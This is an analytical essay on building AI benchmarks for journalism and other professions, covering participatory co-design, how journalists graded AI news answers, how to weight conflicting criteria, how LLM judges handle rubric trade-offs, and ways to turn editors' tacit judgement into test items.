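Most participants dealt with this variety by judging models on the story they were working on. They tried a prompt, read the output and changed the prompt until they were satisfied, which some called "vibe-based" evaluation. This seems reasonable for a single story, but it is less useful to an editor who has to choose one model for 50 people, because nobody can compare one reporter's impressions with another's.

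Journalistic values were harder to deal with because their meaning and importance changed with the situation. Some participants would accept lower accuracy from a tool that only colleagues use than from one that readers see. Some also thought accuracy might matter less to people who get their local news from social media. Values also conflicted. Publishing quickly leaves less time for checking, and a newsroom that is honest about uncertainty competes with others that make bolder claims. One participant pointed out that disclosure can hurt the business. The workshop did not produce the scoring rule that a benchmark needs for such conflicts.

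Participants had some objections to using language models that even a benchmark score of 100% wouldn't settle. They said that a model can't be transparent when "nobody understands exactly how these things work", and that newsrooms can't hold it accountable if it gives different answers to the same question.

Participants agreed that they needed good test data but not on where to get it. Many preferred their own newsroom's documents, which reflect the work they care about. But if they published these documents, AI companies might train on them and contaminate the test. Public data would let outsiders check the results, but participants had ethical doubts about using other people's material and worried that the data would quickly go out of date. They also kept asking who counts as an expert. Depending on the task, the right person to approve a reference answer might be an editor, a lawyer or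 a reader.

Li and colleagues asked participants whether their organizations would share internal data, for example to test summaries. Several were open to sharing it for research, but no organization agreed to release its data for a public benchmark.

Finally, people and organizations differed in what they needed. Participants in the search group wanted to test prompts from both novices and experts, since a model that works well for an engineer may do badly with a vague request from a busy editor. Another participant said journalism is "not a uniform industry for bias, or accuracy".

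These differences led participants to disagree over what to build. Some wanted one standard benchmark for journalism. It would help newsrooms pressure developers and decide whether to adopt new models, and the industry could share the cost of the data. Many others wanted a cookbook-style method that each newsroom could use to write its own tests. Li and colleagues leaned towards the second group and built evaluation notebooks for newsrooms to adapt.

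A designer could have guessed most of these findings without a workshop, including that context matters and that good data is scarce. Li and colleagues call the lack of expert-checked data a well-known problem. The details are more valuable. For example, an engineer working alone might well score every summary by the same criteria, and one remark from a reporter would be enough to correct the mistake.

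### How much power did participants have?

People use "co-design" for very different arrangements. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use stories about future technology, applies a scale with four levels: consult, include, collaborate and own. On this scale, participants "own" a project only if they have authority over the outcome. The most common level was the lowest, "consult", at which researchers just ask people for their views. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, adds that the degree of involvement affects how much influence people have over a model's behaviour, its data and the criteria for evaluating it.

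*Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, distinguishes real influence from consultation by whether participants changed any decisions, but this is hard to verify from projects' own accounts.

Three other projects are useful comparisons. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collected tests of legal reasoning from lawyers and legal scholars. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) asked civil-society organizations in India to help shape a test of health chatbots. *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (Tseng, Young and colleagues, 2025) asked people in the news industry how journalists might run their own language model.

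| Project | What participants could decide | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | How to rate tasks and values, and what to say about them | The final tasks and values, the themes to report and what to build |
| Guha and colleagues | Which legal tasks to submit | The framework, the type of question and which tasks to accept |
| Hamna and colleagues | Organizations suggested topics and criteria; paid workers wrote questions and rated answers | The final topics and criteria, and which questions to use |
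| Tseng and colleagues | On what terms they would join a shared project | How to combine their views into a proposal |

Of these groups, the lawyers had the most direct influence on a finished benchmark. The organisers issued a call for tasks in August 2022 and publicised it through mailing lists and conferences. They asked for tasks that either tested an interesting legal skill or would be useful in practice, then checked the submissions for legal errors. Contributors became co-authors of the paper, which has 40 authors. This gave them public credit and a reason to care about the quality of the result.

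But the organisers had made some important choices before anyone replied. In an earlier paper, also called *LegalBench* (2022), Guha, Ho and colleagues presented 44 tasks of their own and a framework that American law students learn for analysing cases, known as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). Suppose a court needs to know where a company has its principal place of business (the issue). The rule is that this is where its senior officers direct the company. The company sells mostly in Texas and has a factory in Florida, but its chief executive and board work in California (the application), so the answer is California (the conclusion). Three of the four organisers were at Stanford's law school, so lawyers had chosen the framework, but most contributors had no say in it.

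The final benchmark also depended heavily on existing material. The team made 86 of its 162 tasks by reworking three datasets of contracts and merger agreements into short questions. Other tasks used data that legal scholars had labelled for their own research and never published. Contracts and corporate law therefore dominate, and only one task covers the law of evidence. An open call attracts tasks that people already have or can easily make, and these are not necessarily the tasks that a blueprint of legal work would include.

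LegalBench accepted only questions with objectively correct answers, and 112 of its tasks have only two possible answers, such as yes or no. The organisers also kept documents short because most models at the time could process only a few pages. Newer models can handle longer documents. The restriction to objective questions matters more, because clients often need a lawyer for questions on which reasonable lawyers could disagree.

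For the Indian project, the researchers talked to a representative from each of five community health organizations in the summer of 2025. Four of the organizations already ran a chatbot. The representatives described what people ask, what a good answer looks like and what had gone wrong with their chatbots. The researchers turned these conversations into eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives. Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. In one, a person with dengue wants to know if eating papaya leaves would help. In another, a person with diabetes doesn't feel like taking tablets.

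These questions are much closer to what people ask a chatbot than medical exam questions are. However, the benchmark left out much of the organizations' advice on scoring. They had said that a good answer should start by asking for missing details, reassure people without telling them what to do, and take account of the user's family and social situation. Because the test consisted of single answers and the raters weren't medical experts, Hamna and colleagues reduced this to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. A chatbot that began by asking the user a question, as the organizations recommended, would probably lose points for completeness.

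The workers had also adapted 260 questions from real chatbot logs into each language. These were the researchers' most realistic material, but they didn't use them to score models because many made little sense outside the original conversation. The invented questions tended to be less urgent than real ones, and some followed the researchers' examples rather closely. After seeing a question about a snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites.

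Tseng and colleagues offered journalists the most power, but the offer was hypothetical. They had planned to build a demonstration model with a senior product manager from a national news organization, but decided they first needed to understand the industry better. They interviewed 20 people, including reporters, editors, executives and union organizers. In each hour-long interview, they showed the participant an invitation to join a fictional "Newsroom Tooling Alliance" and asked what would make them accept or refuse.

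The result is a proposal for a cooperative in which news organizations would pool some of their archives, share any revenue according to what they had contributed, and vote on what the model could do. One participant liked the idea of offering journalists an ownership stake instead of "a bunch of happy talk". Members would also evaluate the model. If they voted for automatic sports reports, for example, they would check whether the scores were right, whether the reports described male and female athletes in equally empowering ways, and whether important context was missing.

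Nobody built the model, so journalists have never exercised their authority over it in a real decision. The interviews suggest why doing so might be difficult. One participant doubted the alliance could pay as much for an archive as OpenAI would, and said commercial pressure might force newsrooms to go with the larger company.

Four of the five researchers returned to the subject in April 2026 with a workshop for about 40 people at Brown University. They argue that outsiders can have little influence over general-purpose models (the "participatory ceiling") and that a single profession is a more promising place to start. The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026) lists benchmarks for particular fields among the possible "levers of control". Hilke Schellmann of New York University argued for them at the workshop,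 criticising "vibe check" evaluations and calling for more rigorous tests that draw on experts.

Developers can ignore a workshop's conclusions, and a benchmark gives journalists control only if developers or employers act on the scores. Union contracts are more dependable because employers have to follow them. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told the Brown workshop that the union had won provisions on AI in 67 collective agreements, such as limiting its use to assisting journalists.

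### Who was missing?

The Northwestern organisers chose people who knew AI. This made the discussion better informed, but it excluded journalists who avoid AI and might have had the most serious objections. Only three of the 23 participants had "reporter" in their job title. The fact-checking group consisted of two directors of technology, an engineer and a director from nonprofit or public media. They may have known a lot about fact-checking, but it would have been sensible to include a professional fact-checker.

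The groups were also very small, and only one group discussed each topic. Three people discussed uncertainty, for instance, and there is no way to know whether another three would have said something quite different. A job analysis would have followed these discussions with a large survey, but the Northwestern survey came before the workshop and went only to the participants.

Projects can involve larger numbers of practitioners. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can support language teaching, drew on 221 education practitioners. Its developers thank a smaller group for helping to guide the project, so even there most of the practitioners probably contributed time and expertise without deciding much.

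The Northwestern findings are harder to check because the discussions weren't recorded. The note-takers wrote down what they considered important while also leading the discussion, and were told to use their own interpretation. Another team can't listen to the conversations and see whether it would find the same four themes. Not recording was reasonable, since employees might have said much less about their newsrooms' problems on tape. But the findings are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

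Small newsrooms could benefit a great deal from AI but have the least time to evaluate it. Only one participant worked in local media, as an AI strategist with less than a year's experience in journalism. Hamna and colleagues had the same problem with the Indian organizations, which were willing to help but could spare only a few hours. The researchers didn't pay them but plan to in future. Paying people for their time seems like the obvious solution, and would probably get more small newsrooms to take part than inviting them again.

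No readers took part, even though participants named them as possible judges of a good answer. The Indian project did better by having people who use chatbots write the questions. Still, its 15 writers were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university. Any questions they wrote on behalf of someone unlike themselves, such as a grandmother in a village, might differ from the ones that person would ask.

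Even well-chosen experts may not know how to help. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes sessions in which experts wrote criteria for a language model judge. Many had never done anything like it, and some kept losing track of what the judge was for. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand. Sending participants the material a week early would be an easy improvement.

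### Does co-design make a benchmark more valid?

Li and colleagues argue that designing benchmarks with practitioners makes them more valid. If practitioners describe the situations in which they use a model, designers can build tests that resemble those situations, which should increase ecological validity. If practitioners explain what "accuracy" means in each situation, the scores should come closer to measuring it, which should increase construct validity. Both arguments are plausible, but a search found no studies comparing benchmarks built with and without co-design, so the gain in validity has not been measured.

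The Indian project offers a little indirect evidence that it matters who takes part. Native speakers and two model judges rated the same answers by the same criteria. The model judges' ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the native speakers' ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In pairwise comparisons, the native speakers preferred the model Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o, one of the judges, preferred Sarvam-M. A benchmark without the human raters could therefore have ranked a different model first.

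This evidence doesn't show that the participants were right. They told the researchers they found accuracy hard to judge, and in medicine accuracy matters most. The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of co-design, because a company could hire native speakers to rate answers without letting them decide anything.

A better study would give two teams the same budget to build a benchmark for the same newsroom tasks. One team would design its benchmark with journalists, while the other would only pay journalists to write items. Both would test the same models. Editors who had worked on neither benchmark would then use the models in their jobs and rank them. If the co-designed benchmark's ranking was closer to the editors', the extra meetings would have been worth it.

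Until someone does this, a workshop still looks like a sensible investment. One day with 23 people is cheap compared with building a benchmark like GDPval, and it can reveal mistakes before anyone pays for the items. The bigger risk is that nothing comes of the discussion. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that the results of such workshops often end up as written reports, when they could be tests that developers rerun on every new version of a model. The Northwestern team did produce tests, but of the six tasks and six values the journalists discussed, its notebooks test only one task, extracting information, and score it for accuracy and, in one case, uncertainty.

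## How do a profession's values become tasks and scores?

Newsrooms care about accountability and timeliness as well as accuracy, but accuracy is easier to turn into a number.

Designers build values into a benchmark when they choose the tasks, decide what counts as success, and decide how much of one quality to trade for another. Two editors who agree that accuracy comes first could easily build benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite orders. One might test models on checking figures, accept no errors, and be willing to wait an extra hour for a slightly more reliable story, while the other tests them on summaries, forgives errors that wouldn't mislead a reader, and wouldn't wait ten minutes for the same gain.

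### Where do the values come from?

Value-sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Designers list everyone the technology will affect, including people who never use it, and what each of them has at stake. They interview or observe these people to find out what their values mean in practice, and examine which features of the technology support or undermine those values. They often revise the list based on what they learn from the interviews.

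For a benchmark of news summaries, the people with a stake would include the reporter, the reader and anyone the story names. A man whose charges were dropped has a strong interest in the summary mentioning it. One item could therefore use an article that reports the arrest at the top and the dropped charges in the last paragraph, and give points only to a summary that includes both. A designer who asked only reporters what they wanted from a summary might not think of this item.

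Professional codes of ethics are a quicker source of criteria, because members of the profession have already argued about what belongs in them. In *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism*, Nishal, Li and Diakopoulos (2024) propose testing models against newsrooms' codes and style guides, such as those of Reuters and the New York Times. They build on *Leveraging Professional Ethics for Responsible AI*, an article by Diakopoulos and others about turning principles such as truth and independence into requirements for AI systems. They would also score outputs on news values, the qualities that make editors run a story, so a summary would have to be newsworthy as well as coherent.

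Some parts of a professional code are easy to turn into tasks and scores. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to explain why they granted a source anonymity. A designer could give a model interview notes in which a nurse asks the reporter not to name her because she fears losing her job. A good story would give that reason without making her identifiable, and a grader can check both. The same code asks journalists to balance the public's need for information against the harm a story might do. A grader can't check that by looking for a particular sentence, because the code doesn't state how much harm is too much.

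Codes also leave out rules that human reporters don't need to be told, such as not to cite a web page that doesn't exist. They can also have faults. Nishal and her co-authors cite research criticizing the Associated Press's stylebook for treating sport as male by default, and suggest that turning a code into tests could help people in a profession notice such problems. A designer who treated the stylebook as the correct answer would give models higher scores for repeating its faults.

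### Should a benchmark test what workers want help with?

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by total wages, which reflect what employers could save more than what workers would like help with. A designer who cares about the workers could instead ask them what help they want.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 O*NET tasks that can be done on a computer. The survey ran from January to May 2025. Participants first described their work in a short spoken interview. For each task they knew, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do each task.

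Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average rating above 3, the midpoint. Their most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69% of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. These averages can hide disagreement, since a task would land in the middle if half the workers strongly wanted it automated and half strongly opposed it.

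Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings into four zones:

| | Workers want AI to do it | Workers don't want AI to do it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | Green Light | Red Light |
| AI can't do it yet | R&D Opportunity | Low Priority |

They also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks these companies were trying to automate. About 41% of the matches fell in the right-hand column. Chatbot usage records were a poor guide to workers' wishes too. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in the winter of 2024–25, so a designer who took tasks from chat logs would have missed many of the people who most wanted help.

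The experts' ratings are now badly out of date. As models improve, some tasks can move from "R&D Opportunity" to "Green Light" and others from "Low Priority" to "Red Light." Workers' wishes matter more as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

A survey rating doesn't show which part of a task people want to keep doing themselves. Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* by interviewing 20 science journalists, all current or former freelancers, about writing pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to editors. In interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, the researchers followed value-sensitive design and showed participants mock-ups of four imaginary AI tools that differed in who started the task, what the tool did and how much control the writer had.

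Most participants welcomed help with gathering information, such as finding outlets that wanted stories on their subject. They also liked feedback that flagged possible problems and let them decide what to change, and half ranked the feedback tool first. Nearly all rejected model-written text, and most wanted the core idea of the story to be their own. One compared writing a pitch to going to the gym: it may be painful, but "you can't have someone do it for you". Some would still accept a generated draft if they were exhausted or afraid of rejection.

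The researchers identified nine values behind these answers, including autonomy, a distinctive voice, skill development, efficiency and good relationships with editors. Some of these could become test items. For example, one participant worried that the feedback tool would flag a sensational phrase she had chosen on purpose, so a benchmark of feedback could include deliberate stylistic choices and deduct points when a model "corrects" them. Skill development is much harder to test because a single answer can't show whether a reporter will be a worse writer in two years. Awarding points for a finished draft also rewards the kind of help these journalists thought would make them worse writers.

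A benchmark for journalists should include drafting even if they would rather not automate it, because journalists don't always decide what a newsroom automates. An employer may replace freelancers' drafts with generated ones whether the freelancers like it or not, and if nobody has tested the task independently, the employer will probably rely on the developer's demonstration. A benchmark showing that the drafts often omit a study's limitations would be useful to the editor, and even more useful to a union negotiating over the change.

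Developers may train for the benchmark, as OpenAI did for GDPval, and so speed up the automation that workers wanted to avoid. Keeping the items private would reduce this risk. Developers with money at stake can also write their own tests, so leaving a task out of a public benchmark probably does more to deprive workers of evidence than to protect them. But the benchmark should give separate scores for tasks that workers want automated and tasks that they don't. Otherwise, a model could rise in the ranking and seem more helpful to journalists because it got better at work they want to keep.

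### How journalists graded news answers

Once designers have chosen a task, they have to define a good answer. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran the largest study in which journalists did this for AI assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 core questions about the news.

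The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Staff put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and asked each assistant to use their own organization's reporting where possible. Organizations that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

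They graded each answer on five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotes.
- Sourcing, meaning whether the sources that the assistant gave support its claims.
- Whether the answer separates opinion from fact.
- Editorialization, meaning whether the assistant added opinions or value judgements that were not in the source.
- Whether a non-expert would get enough context to understand the answer.

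For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Written and video briefings gave examples of the difference between "some" and "significant". Each organization also checked that its journalists had good evidence for every significant issue, which was better at catching grades that were too harsh than grades that were too lenient.

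Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any size. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

Gemini's result depended heavily on the sourcing criterion, on which 72% of its answers had significant issues. In one of them, a reply to Radio France's question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as though it were news, altered the quote, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A journalist would consider this a disgrace. But a reader who never clicks on links might be as happy with a correct answer from Gemini that had no proper source as with a correct answer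 from Perplexity. The study's definition of success reflects what broadcasters value, and no readers took part in the grading.

Broadcasters also have their own interests. The EBU uses the findings to argue for regulation and for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. The editorialization question covered only answers that used the grader's own organization as a source, so it measured harm to the publisher as well as to the reader. These concerns are legitimate, but readers designing a benchmark might have left that question out and asked whether the answer was easy to follow.

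The choice of questions also affected the results. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU picked the 30 questions from a longer list based on how many participating organizations had published something on each subject. A list with more questions like the World Cup one would have produced a much better headline result.

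The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a search found no new round in 2026. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the 45% figure at an event in Geneva (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then, the assistants it had tested were more than a year old and their developers had replaced most of the models behind them, so the figure is not a good estimate of how often today's assistants go wrong.

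### Same subject, different definitions of success

More recent tests of AI and news have produced very different results, partly because the models are better and partly because the researchers measured something different. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, in six languages. An answer was correct if the chatbot picked the right option out of five. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%.

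Gemini went from last place in the EBU study to first in this test. It was a newer version, and it had written the questions, which may have helped it a little. But the test gave no credit for good sourcing, which had been Gemini's major weakness in the EBU study. Suzgun and colleagues analysed citations separately from accuracy.

Follow-up tests show how many errors a lenient definition of success can hide. Removing the answer options from one day's questions lowered accuracy by 16–17% on average. With a false detail added to the questions, models that had been right 88% to 96% of the time were right only 19% to 70% of the time. Readers often misremember details, so adding false ones is a realistic test of a news assistant.

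In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out to base the definition on expert standards. Their organization, Forum AI, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information, and turned their answers into guidelines for scoring source quality, factuality and neutrality. Other experts tested the guidelines, and the team revised them until the experts' verdicts were consistent. The team then adjusted model judges to imitate the experts, and wrote or collected 3,135 prompts, about 500 of which it replaces every month. (An unrelated 2024 benchmark of the same name, for Chinese-language journalism, scored writing skill and safety separately.)

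Revising the guidelines improved agreement among the experts. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance. When experts sorted sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, alpha rose from 0.74 with the first guidelines to 0.82 with the final ones.

High agreement shows that people can apply a standard consistently, but the standard itself may be debatable. NewsBench's guidelines flag a news outlet as state-controlled if the state compromises its editorial independence. They flag Al Jazeera, Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle. Many journalists would dispute Al Jazeera's inclusion, but graders who follow the guidelines will flag it anyway, and a model that cites it will score lower.

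Less conspicuous rules can matter as much:

| | EBU | Wilde and colleagues | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Journalists | Model judges that imitate experts | Software that checks the chosen option |
| Answer cites no source | Significant sourcing issue | No source-quality score | No effect on accuracy |
| Claim is disputed or ambiguous | The journalist decides | Counts as true | Questions ask only about concrete facts |
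| Answer lacks context | A criterion of its own | Not a separate criterion | No effect on accuracy |

Wilde and colleagues exclude answers without sources from NewsBench's average source-quality score, so a model can raise its score without improving its answers. Suppose a model cites excellent sources in half its answers and poor ones in the rest. If it stopped citing the poor sources and cited nothing in their place, its score would go up. Under the EBU's rule, the same change would make its result worse. Excluding these answers is reasonable if the aim is to measure the quality of the sources a model does cite, but an editor reading the score would probably expect it to reflect missing sources too.

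### How should designers combine the criteria?

Participants at the Northwestern workshop pointed out that journalistic values conflict, for example when checking a story delays it. A benchmark that scores both accuracy and timeliness has to address this conflict.

Suppose that model A gets the facts right in 95% of stories but finishes only 50% of them before the deadline. Model B gets 85% right and finishes 90% in time. The most common solution is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If accuracy has weight w and timeliness has the rest, A wins when:

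0.95w + 0.50(1 − w) > 0.85w + 0.90(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.10w > 0.40(1 − w), or w > 0.8, so Model A wins only if accuracy has more than 80% of the weight.

| | Accuracy weight 50% | Accuracy weight 75% | Accuracy weight 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.725 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| Model B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.855 |

An editor who considers accuracy three times as important as timeliness might choose the middle column and be surprised that B wins, because the models differ four times as much on timeliness as on accuracy. Asking practitioners to rate the importance of each value, as the Northwestern organizers did, is a good way to choose topics but a poor way to set weights. Out of 100 stories, A gets 10 fewer wrong but delivers 40 more late, so it would be better to ask whether one wrong story is worse than four late ones. If it is, A is the better model. Most editors could answer that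 question, though their answers would differ between a live blog and an investigation.

Weighted sums also let a model offset terrible work on one criterion with excellent work on another. With equal weights, a model that always met its deadlines but got 40% of its stories wrong would score 0.80 and beat model A. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum. If the newsroom requires at least 90% accuracy, model B is disqualified regardless of its speed.

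Minimums have their own weakness, because tiny differences near the line decide the result. On a benchmark of 100 independent items, a model that is right 90% of the time in the long run would score below 90 by chance in about 42% of tests. A minimum average also doesn't limit how bad any one answer can be. The EBU avoided this problem by applying its minimum to each answer, so a significant issue on any criterion counted against the assistant, and good context couldn't make up for a false claim. But the headline figure counts an answer with one bad source the same as an answer that is entirely wrong.

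Designers can also report the scores separately. Wilde and colleagues tested four leading models and found that the models failed in different ways, some of which a single score would have hidden. With separate scores, a fact-checking desk and a live blog can use the same benchmark and choose different models. But readers must then make the hard decision of how to weigh the scores, and they may have thought about it much less than the designer. Developers can also advertise whichever score looks best.

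It seems most useful to publish separate scores along with the weight at which the ranking changes. "B is better unless accuracy carries more than 80% of the weight" is barely longer than "B is better", and it lets readers who value accuracy differently reach their own conclusion. Minimum scores are best for errors that no newsroom would accept, however fast the work is done.

### What happens when the rubric doesn't set the weights?

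Many rubrics list criteria without saying how to weigh them. A human grader may notice the gap and ask, but a model judge will often pick a winner anyway. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls it "silent value completion" when a judge's verdict depends on a trade-off that neither the rubric nor the judge has stated.

In one example, the question is how to get to campus. The first answer suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. The second recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric gives credit for naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and using at most 12 words, so each answer meets two criteria. If the first two criteria are weighted 35% each and the other two 15% each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the shorter answer wins by the same margin.

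To find out how judges handle such conflicts, the researchers created 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems such as sums and unit conversions. Each answer passed or failed on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, the judges saw only which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't misread anything. The instructions told them to choose a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to call the pair equal or undetermined. The instructions specifically banned majority voting.

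Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the pairs with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. They were right about all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. They should not have named a winner for any of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, but they named one for between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of them.

The researchers then swapped the order of the answers, because some judges favour whichever comes first. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer both times, that answer was ahead on more criteria than the other. The judges' choices therefore matched a majority vote across the criteria, which the instructions had banned. If a newsroom's rubric had three criteria for style and one for accuracy, a judge like this would choose an answer with better style even if it contained a factual error.

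Reasoning nearly solved the problem when the rule was clear. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But the rule has to be stated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions didn't mention trade-offs, it named one in 176 of 400 cases. In 119 of those, it gave no hint of the trade-off it had made, so a reader would think the verdict followed from the rubric.

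These were artificial problems with an unusually high share of conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often this happens on a real benchmark. Designers can fix this with little effort by having the judge score each criterion and using ordinary software to apply the weights. They then know which weights produced the ranking and can change them without running the judge again.

A rubric can also leave its words undefined. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how models settle on one meaning of a contested term without mentioning the others. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. A judge scoring "neutrality" or "harm" also has to choose a meaning, and weights don't help if it misunderstands what the editors meant.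 Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often this distorts scores. Still, it is a good reason to write guidelines as specific as NewsBench's, since people can at least see the line about Al Jazeera and object to it.

Designers who can't agree on an exact weight for each criterion can use a range. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two AI systems on four criteria and also chosen an overall winner. A strict rule, under which the winner can't be worse on any criterion, settled 78.0% of the comparisons. A second rule let each criterion's weight vary between 20% and 40% and named a winner only if every allowed combination of weights gave the same result. It settled 80.5%. The extra verdicts were less reliable, contradicting the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule.

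In the newsroom example, editors who agreed that accuracy should carry between 85% and 95% of the weight would all choose model A without having to settle on an exact weight. If their range was 70% to 90%, neither model would win, and the editors would have to discuss the weight further.

A weighted sum cannot express an absolute rule, such as never naming a victim of a sexual offence, whatever range of weights it uses. Enough good work elsewhere could always make up for breaking the rule. Pan and colleagues note that such vetoes need a separate rule. A designer could fail any answer that names the victim, whatever its other scores, and report the number of these failures next to the average score.

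## How can tacit judgement be turned into test items?

A ban on naming victims is easy to test because it is a written rule. But editors also reject stories for unwritten reasons that they may struggle to explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

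The philosopher Donald Schön applied a similar idea to the professions in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He argued that architects, therapists and engineers rarely receive a well-defined problem, and that much of their skill lies in working out what the problem is. Most benchmark items don't test this skill because their instructions already state the problem.

### Getting practitioners to say what they noticed

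An editor who is asked what makes a good story will probably repeat the style guide. Psychologists who study expertise instead ask about particular decisions, using a family of methods called cognitive task analysis. They ask which cues the expert noticed, what the expert expected to happen next and which options came to mind.

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of these methods, the critical decision method, in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. It builds on Flanagan's critical incident technique. The expert chooses a difficult case from their own experience, and the interviewer goes through it with them several times. First, the expert tells the story. Then they draw up a timeline and mark each decision the expert made. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what it reminded them of and what else they could have done. Finally, they discuss what a beginner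 would have got wrong.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method in 1993 with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before the test results came back. Many of the nurses attributed this to intuition. The interviews produced a list of specific cues, over a third of which were not in the medical literature at the time.

People can't always explain their decisions, and they sometimes invent a plausible reason afterwards. Comparing good and bad work helps to catch these invented reasons. A designer can show an editor two stories written from the same notes and ask which one she would publish and why. If she points to a sentence, the designer can change only that sentence and see whether she changes her mind.

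Employers have long used situational judgement tests to assess tacit judgement. Each question describes an awkward situation at work and lists several responses, which experienced people have rated in advance. These tests are easy to score, but candidates can infer from the listed responses that there is a problem and roughly what it is. A model might therefore choose the right option even if it would never have thought of it without the list.

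### From a reaction to a criterion

Suppose a designer wants to test whether models write fair local news stories. A hypothetical case shows how an editor's reaction could become a criterion:

1. **Collect cases.** The designer gathers stories that editors rejected or heavily rewrote, including some by models.
2. **Ask what the editor noticed.** She says that a model's story about a housing scheme "feels like a press release". When the designer asks where, she points to a "local resident" who praises the scheme. The planning file shows that he is selling the developer the land.
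3. **Name the feature.** The story hides a source's interest in the outcome.
4. **Write a criterion.** "The story explains how each source is connected to the subject."
5. **Try it on new outputs.** The criterion fails a story that quotes the fire service about a fire without explaining why, which no editor would mind. It passes one that calls the landowner "a resident since 1998".
6. **Revise it.** "If the files show that a source stands to gain or lose from the outcome, the story says so." The designer then tries the new version on more stories.

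The final criterion is much easier to grade than "feels like a press release", but it is narrower. The editor may have disliked the story partly because nobody in it opposed the scheme, and testing for that would need another criterion.

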